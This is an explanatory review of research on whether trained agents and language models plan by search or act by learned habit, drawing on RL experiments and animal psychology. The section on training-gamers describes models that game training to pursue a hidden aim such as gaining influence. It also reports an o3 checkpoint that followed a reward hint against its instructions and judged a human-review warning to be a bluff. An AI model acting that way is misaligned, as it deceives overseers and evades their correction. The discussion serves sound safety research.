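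Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that improving single steps can itself create new abilities. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.7^5, or about 17%. They trained models only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models solved some problems they could not solve before, and the product of their single-step success rates predicted their success on whole problems, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. Some individual skills got worse.

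Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a success rate of 0.24% as practically zero and expect no successes in 128 attempts. But a model with that rate would, by the formula above, solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Part of the dispute is therefore about how low a success rate must be to count as zero.

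Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of a trained model's choices produce its gains. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens.

| What writes the answer | Accuracy on one attempt |
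|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token where the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens but accounted for 90.5% of the gain. This supports the view that the base model can already do most of the reasoning. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each, and every one can change the text that follows. Training could therefore still give the model a good deal of control over the answer.

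The trained model seems to have learned which step to take at a particular point. It used the word "wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Using the word more often didn't explain the gain, though, because the fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried for inserting such words didn't reproduce it. Sampling that favoured whole answers with high probability under the base model gave no consistent gain on AIME either.

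With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Better choices therefore don't have to bring the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed. These results fit a middle position, in which training mostly changes when a model takes steps it could already take. That change can make a solution common when it almost never appeared before. All the models in the experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are limited evidence about much larger models.

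### When thinking is worth the delay

Written reasoning earns no reward by itself, and it delays the answer that does. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when training would still favour it. In their formal model, the agent has a thought state τ as well as the usual situation s. Ordinary actions change s and may earn reward, while thought actions change only τ. Each action of either kind multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor γ < 1.

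The best possible policy in this model never thinks. If it would take some action after k thoughts, it could take the same action immediately and avoid multiplying the reward by γ^k. A policy that is still learning may do better by thinking, however. An update replaces an action with a thought only if

γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

where v(s, τ′) is the expected reward after the thought, and q(s, τ, a) is the expected reward from acting now. Suppose γ is 0.9, acting now is worth 0.5, and acting after one thought is worth 0.7. Thinking wins, because 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If training later raises the value of acting at once to 0.65, the agent should stop thinking.

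Hanna and Corrado show this sequence in a corridor of ten squares. The agent begins with two thought states, one in which it walks away from the goal and a second in which it walks towards it. After one round of improvement, it switches to the second thought state before moving. After four rounds, it no longer makes this switch when it is near the goal, and after ten it walks straight to the goal from anywhere. Whether thinking appears therefore depends on the initial policy, which fits the difference between Qwen and Llama.

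The researchers tested whether language models meet the condition by having them add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 5% to 96% when the prompt included intermediate steps. But those steps contained correct partial sums and left only one addition to do, so the result shows that good reasoning would help the model but doesn't show that the model could write that reasoning itself.

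Thinking in this model can work without search. In another experiment, a pretrained agent on a small grid had learned to associate the outputs "A" and "B" with different corners. It then learned to output "A", walk to one corner, output "B" and walk to the other. The labels triggered stored skills, so the agent never had to compare routes. Similarly, a language model that writes "let's use algebra" might only be triggering a method it has already learned.

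The result about the best policy also assumes that the agent can learn the right immediate action for every situation. A network with a fixed number of layers can't learn to answer every Countdown puzzle or mathematical problem correctly straight away, so thinking may remain useful. Hanna and Corrado leave the effect of limited capacity open.

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) describes an agent that learns to choose between real search and a trained response. An A* planner with an accurate world model does the search. The trained response comes from a set of networks that react immediately and were trained to imitate a planner on half of the tasks. A separate network chooses which to use, based on how uncertain the reactive networks are, the distance to the goal and its own recent choices. Each step of planning takes half as much time as a move.

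In all five environments, the agent did better than any fixed strategy. In a simplified Sokoban, it took 24.3 time units on average, compared with 44.7 for the best strategy that always planned to the same depth and 133.0 for always reacting. It reacted in 44% of its decisions and used the longest plans in the rest. When planning took more time, it reacted more often.

The researchers then let the reactive networks keep learning from the planner's moves in three of the environments. As these networks improved, the agent planned less and eventually stopped planning. This shows that training can remove search, but not that training creates it, because designers had built the planner.

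### Whether the writing determines the answer

A page of candidates and checks would be misleading if the model had settled on its answer before writing any of it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of its original answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T of them, the score is

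CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer without the reasoning as with it.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of task. The score fell on 19 of them, and 18 ended below 0.1. It rose on Countdown, as expected for a puzzle that is hard to solve without trying combinations. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence by the end of training and gave an outside reader little help, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better. Rewarding correct answers therefore strengthens written search where it helps, but can leave it with little influence on other tasks.

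A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. A model might guess correctly and then write a check that would have caught a mistake. Cutting the check would change nothing when the guess was right, so the score would be low even if the check sometimes mattered. A high score shows that the answer depends on the text, but it doesn't show that the text describes everything the network computed. Yu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Arcuschin, Matton and others in which written reasoning left out information that had driven the answer.

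Training can change how much the written reasoning matters. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised the score. Adding the score to the reward also raised it and kept accuracy about the same.

### Reasoning that supervises habits

Hebbar's *How training-gamers might function (and win)* describes another way search and trained responses could work together. Training-gamers are models that try to score well in training, often because doing so serves a further goal. In Hebbar's account, these models use explicit reasoning towards a higher goal to supervise their learned heuristics.

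For example, a coding model might aim to gain influence after training. It could handle most tasks with ordinary habits, such as running the tests after each change, and reason about its aim only when something unusual happened. If a habit threatened that aim, the reasoning would override it. This resembles Labiosa and Hanna's agent, except that the supervisor would have a goal of its own. It would also answer part of the objection that search takes too much computation, because the model would seldom need to search.

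A model with a long-term desire for power could be hard to recognise from its written reasoning. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant would bet that such a model could come to rely heavily on a heuristic for seeking reward, because it wouldn't need to think about its long-term aim in most situations. Its reasoning would then look like that of a model that wants reward for its own sake. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both kinds of model.

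One experiment gives some reason to think that a habit can direct a model's written reasoning, instead of being directed by it. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 was given a hint about reward, which it could follow by printing an odd number, against its instructions. Even when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, the checkpoint sometimes followed the hint, and its reasoning often concluded that the warning was a bluff. The reasoning may have led the model to disobey, or a strong habit may have produced reasoning that excused disobeying.

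Hebbar's model would lose support if a trained system regularly followed habits that conflicted with its higher goal, even when it had time to reason and had written down the conflict. It would also lose support if editing the system's reasoning about that goal did not change which habits it used in unfamiliar situations. A fair test would first have to establish what the higher goal was, for instance by deliberately training one into the system. Researchers could then make a rewarded habit harmful to that goal and see whether the system dropped the habit before any new reward or penalty had taught it to.

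## Behavioural tests for search

If a system stops a rewarded habit before any penalty has taught it to stop, it must be using some information about what the habit leads to. Psychologists could not read the computations in an animal's brain, so they used this idea to design experiments in which a planner and a habit learner would act differently. The same tests can be run on networks whose activations researchers cannot access, but only some of them help show whether a system uses search.

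### Making the reward worthless

In outcome devaluation, experimenters change how much an animal values a reward without letting the animal repeat the action that earned it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what the rats did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. In a final test where pressing the lever produced nothing, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

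The lever must produce nothing during the test. Otherwise, a rat could learn from experience that pressing now brings something nasty, and even a pure habit learner would stop. The control group matters because a rat put off any food might press less out of general discomfort. Later retraining confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Suppose pressing a lever has produced food 80% of the time and the food is worth 1. A model-free learner has stored a value of about 0.8 for pressing. If the food becomes worth −1 while the lever is out of reach, the stored value stays at 0.8 and the animal keeps pressing when the lever returns. A model-based learner stores the 80% probability and the food's value separately and multiplies them when it decides, so the value of pressing falls to −0.8 before the animal touches the lever again.

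*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version of the devaluation test with two levers that produce pellets of different flavours. Experimenters devalue one flavour and see whether the animal prefers the other lever. Comparing the levers also controls for general changes in motivation. Animals usually prefer the other lever at first, but after extensive training they may keep choosing the one for the devalued food. The rats in the cross-shaped maze changed in a similar way, from returning to a place to repeating a turn.

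Passing this test shows that the action depends on some representation of its outcome, but it is weaker evidence of search. Seeing a lever might remind the rat of the food it delivers, and dislike of that food might then stop the rat from pressing, without the rat considering any other action. Even with two levers, the sight of each could separately encourage or discourage pressing it.

The devaluation test is harder to run on a network with frozen parameters, since the network can't acquire an aversion to a food through experience. Researchers can retrain it on the outcome alone, or state in its input that the outcome has lost its value. The second method works only if training didn't include similar messages, because otherwise the network could have learned a direct response to them. GPT-OSS-20B failed a roughly similar test when it fetched keys in grids without doors, though it may also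 have misinterpreted the instructions.

### A reward after a rare transition

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal, but the two-step task repeats a similar test hundreds of times by letting the value of later options drift. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave the task to 17 people, who each played 201 trials. A player first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's usual screen 30% of the time. Each second screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money, which changed a little after every trial but stayed between 25% and 75%.

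In this example, one symbol, A, usually leads to a pink screen and the other, B, to a blue one. A player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins. Each learner valued every option at 0.5 beforehand and moves its estimate halfway towards the latest result.

The habit learner credits the reward to the symbol it chose. The value of A rises to 0.75 and the value of B stays at 0.5, so the learner will probably choose A again.

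The planner credits the blue option that paid, which rises to 0.75. It then works out what each symbol is worth:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It will probably switch to B, the symbol that usually leads to the blue screen, even though choosing A has just won it money.

To separate the two strategies, researchers calculate how often a player repeats the first choice after each combination of result and transition. A habit learner repeats it more after a win, whether the transition was common or rare. A planner does so only if the transition was common, and repeats the choice less when a win follows a rare transition. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their players. They then fitted a model that mixed the two strategies. For the median player, the weight was 61% on model-free (habit) values and 39% on model-based (planning)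 values.

Daw and colleagues also suggested that the brain might use a planner's predictions to train a habit system, which could later make the same choices without planning. AlphaZero's training is similar, in that a tree search supplies the targets for the network. If people do the same, a choice that fits the planner's pattern might come from a habit that planning has already trained.

### Habits that imitate planning

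Akam and colleagues showed that a learner can produce the planner's pattern without working out where a choice leads. They simulated several agents on the original task and on a simplified version designed for animals. In the simplified version, the usual transition happened 80% of the time and each second-step state had only one action. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped occasionally.

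The change was meant to give planning an advantage. On the original task, the best-tuned planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best-tuned simple habit learner on 55.8%, so an animal would gain nothing by planning. On the simplified task, the planner won on 64.9% and the habit learner on 59.4%.

However, the simplified task made the standard analysis unreliable. Even the simple habit learner now appeared to take transitions into account. On trials where it chose the better action, it tended to start with a stronger preference for that action, and a win after a usual transition was more likely. Correcting for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed this false signal.

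Two cleverer agents still looked like planners after the correction. One, called "reward-as-cue", treated the end of each trial as a signal for the next choice. If action A usually leads to state a and B to state b, it learned this table:

| What happened last | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in state a | A |
| Reward in state b | B |
| No reward in state a | B |
| No reward in state b | A |

If this agent chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and wins, the table specifies B as its next choice. The planner would probably also choose B, but the reward-as-cue agent is following a fixed habit that model-free training can produce. Researchers can detect this agent by checking whether earlier trials affect its choices, because it responds only to the last trial, while a planner is also influenced by earlier ones, to a gradually decreasing degree.

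That check doesn't detect the other agent, "latent-state". This agent keeps a running estimate of which state is currently more likely to produce a win, and follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is probably better and B if b is. Starting from an even estimate, one win in b raises the probability that b is better to 80%. A second win there raises it to about 94%, ignoring the chance that the states have just swapped. Earlier trials therefore affect this agent's choices much as they affect a planner's, and the two agents won equally often. The latent-state agent infers which state is better, but it never evaluates A or B by predicting the result of choosing it.

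Researchers can sometimes tell the two models apart by fitting both to the exact sequence of choices. They can also change the task, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, where the usual transitions occasionally reverse and A starts leading mostly to b. B is then no longer always the better choice after a reward in b, so both fixed mappings fail.

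A network trained through many reversals might learn to track which state is rewarded and which transition is more common. It could then choose its action from a table with one entry for each of the four combinations. It would use the same information as a planner, and in a task with only two actions, it would be hard to distinguish the table from a very short search by behaviour alone.

### A learning method that training created

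This objection matters for a well-known result in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018). Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network that received its previous action and reward along with each new observation. The network trained on many related problems, so it could do better by learning something about each problem as it played. Wang and colleagues then froze the parameters and tested it.

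On a two-step task with an 80% chance of the usual transition, the frozen network's choices followed the planner's pattern in all eight training runs. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which the usual transition had a 75% chance and one second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. When the researchers withheld the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance because, like the bandit-playing agent described earlier, it could keep a record of past rewards only in its activations.

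The network had therefore acquired a learning method different from the one that trained it. On another task, where the odds changed quickly at some times and slowly at others, its behaviour implied a learning rate that rose when the changes were quick. The implied rate was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 the training algorithm used.

The two-step result doesn't establish that the method includes planning, and the 2016 paper noted other interpretations. In 2018, Wang and colleagues looked at the effect of earlier trials and concluded that the pattern ruled out an alternative model-free mechanism. Their analysis is good evidence against the reward-as-cue habit, which depends only on the last trial, but it can't exclude the latent-state agent, whose choices depend on earlier trials in much the same way as a planner's.

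Later work supports the latent-state explanation. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and fitted several kinds of model to the networks' choices. The planner and the latent-state learner fitted best overall, but only the latent-state learner's predicted probabilities matched the networks' from trial to trial. With more training, the networks came closer to the latent-state learner.

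Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, compared the strategies in finer detail. They expressed an agent's preference as

L = log[P(A₁) / P(A₂)]

where P(A₁) and P(A₂) are its probabilities of choosing the two actions. They then plotted how much L changed after each kind of trial, for every starting value of L. Two agents that repeat their choices equally often can still differ in how much a surprising win moves them when they already have a strong preference. The trained network's plot resembled that of an agent that infers which state is better, rather than that of a model-based reinforcement learner. The match wasn't exact, since the network's earlier history slightly distorted its updates, and before training had finished its plot didn't resemble any standard model.

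The best reading of this evidence is that model-free training produced a network that infers the current state of its world and acts on that inference. The behaviour looks model-based because the inference uses the structure of the task, but it doesn't establish that the network compares actions by their predicted results.

Another experiment in the 2016 paper shows that a learned rule can look like foresight. The agent had five pulls on a set of 11 slot-machine arms. One arm paid 5 and nine paid 1, but the agent wasn't told which was which. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that paid 5. A payment of 0.2, for instance, meant the second arm. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, earning 20.55 on average. It gave up reward now to earn more later, as a planner would. But it could have done this by following a two-step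 rule, which is to pull the eleventh arm and then the arm its payment indicates. Training could have found and stored this rule, so the agent wouldn't have had to compare options while playing.

### Running to the wrong end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened less often when the coin was elsewhere in some of the training levels.

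This shows what the agent learned to pursue, but not how it chooses its jumps. One agent might run right and jump whenever an obstacle comes close, while another might predict where several possible jumps would land and choose the one that takes it farthest right. Both would run past the coin, and Barnett's lander showed that, in principle, a policy can fail this way without search.

Later experiments suggest that "the agent learned the wrong goal" is often too simple an explanation. Mini and colleagues' maze network had two targets, while Brown and Young's agents responded to features that many objects share.

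A counterpart to the wall in the T-shaped maze would be a level where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a climb to the left. An agent that only runs right would get stuck, but one that searches far enough ahead could find the route.

### Returning to remembered food

More natural environments give agents more chances to behave as if they were planning, but also make that behaviour harder to interpret. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents with recurrent networks to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent could see only the nearest 9 by 11 squares. It had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and eating at one place temporarily used up the food there. It earned a reward of 0.5 per step while its health, food, drink and energy were all above half, and 0.3 if one of them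 fell below half.

In a new landscape, the trained agents explored in widening loops and then returned to food patches they had found. They preferred patches where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more prey. Agents without recurrence did much worse, so performance depended on memory. Linear probes on the recurrent activations could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

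Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe their agents' behaviour as planning-like and emerging without an explicit world model. The return trips are good evidence of memory, and the agents' preferences show that they use several features of a place. But a trained response could draw the agents towards remembered patches in proportion to these features, without the agents predicting what would happen on the way.

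The probe result is weaker than it first appears. In some experiments, the researchers had trained the network to report its own current position as well as to earn reward. Without this extra training, the probes fell to chance, so ordinary reward training hadn't produced the representation alone. Knowing where an agent is also helps to predict where it will go. An agent at the eastern edge can't go farther east, and these agents often returned to their starting point. A probe could exploit such regularities even if the network had no plan. (Removing the extra training hurt performance in large landscapes but not in small ones, so the information was useful for finding the way over long distances.)

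Devaluation wouldn't be easy to interpret here either. An agent that has drunk enough should stop going to water, which looks like a response to a change in the water's value. But the agent could observe its thirst throughout training, so it could have learned when to approach water without predicting that drinking would quench it.

### Language models on the two-step task

Researchers have used the two-step task to argue that a language model works like a human mind. The model, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers report that it predicts people's choices well, even when a story about magic carpets replaces the task's usual story about spaceships.

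Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether this required a model trained on human choices. They gave five other language models a description of the task's reward structure but no extra training. For each of 300 human decisions, they had a model answer 150 times and counted how many answers matched the person's choice. If c answers matched, the model's error for that decision was

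−log(c / 150)

With natural logarithms, 120 matches give an error of 0.22 and 75 matches give 0.69. The models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, and some differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison is rough because Centaur's error comes directly from the probabilities it assigns to words, but it supports Da Pelo and colleagues' conclusion that matching human choices doesn't show that a model uses human mechanisms.

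The score is also very weak evidence about search. People in this task mix habits with planning, so a perfect planner would match them imperfectly and a good imitator could match them without planning. A better test would have a language model play the game itself and measure how rare transitions affect its next choice. The game should use unfamiliar names, since the model may have read about the two-step task, and should sometimes reverse the usual transitions. If the model wrote out its reasoning, it might succeed by searching in the text rather than within a single pass through the network.

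A devaluation test could use an agent trained to work with two tools that produce different types of file. Researchers would then train it on documents explaining that one type of file has become harmful, without mentioning the tools. If the agent stopped using the tool that made those files, without any feedback, its choice would have to depend on what the tool produces. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 came close, because invented documents changed what the model believed about its grader. But the documents described the grader's preferences about the coding choice itself, so the model didn't have to work out which action led to the preferred result.

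### What each test can rule out

A system can pass any of these tests without search, and a system that does search can fail them.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What could still explain a pass | Why a searching system might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved goal | A fixed sequence of movements | Approaching some feature of the goal | It is searching for a different target |
| Devalued outcome | Acting only on a stored value for each action | A learned link from action to outcome, with no comparison of options | A practised habit overrides the search |
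| Reward after a rare transition | Repeating whatever has just paid | Inferring which state pays, then following a fixed rule | It has the wrong transition probabilities |
| Blocked route | Always moving straight towards the goal | A learned response to walls | Its map is wrong, or the detour is too long for its search |
| Extra computing time | Finishing all useful computation at the first step | Improving a single plan, or waiting for one route to become active | It has already finished, or its design can't use the time |

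A simple rule can sometimes pass the blocked-route test, which seems the most demanding of these. A reader discussing *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post that compares psychologists' idea of goal-directed behaviour with planning in AI, gave the example of an agent that keeps its right hand on the wall. The agent has no map, but this rule gets it through any maze that has no loops. In the T-shaped maze with the left arm blocked, it would go up the stem, turn right and reach the cheese by the back passage. It would take the same path if the left arm were open. The experimenter therefore has to check that the system takes the short route when it is open and changes course only when it is blocked.

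Giving a system extra computing time tests something different, because neither the goal nor the route changes. The Sokoban agent did better when it stood still, which showed that it was still working on the puzzle, but not that it was comparing routes. A chess network with a fixed number of layers gains nothing from a longer wait, even if those layers look ahead.

As with the wall in the T-shaped maze, an agent could pass any of these tests with responses it had learned from similar changes in training. Combining changes makes this harder. If any one of ten outcomes can lose its value and a wall can go in any of 20 places, there are 200 combinations. Researchers could train an agent on each change separately and test it only on the combinations. An agent that relied on a separate stored response for every case would then fail. An agent could still pass by combining two general responses,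 one that avoids worthless outcomes and one that goes round walls. To make that less likely, the experimenter could put the wall where going round it takes more effort than the best outcome is worth, so that the agent should settle for a nearer, less valuable one.
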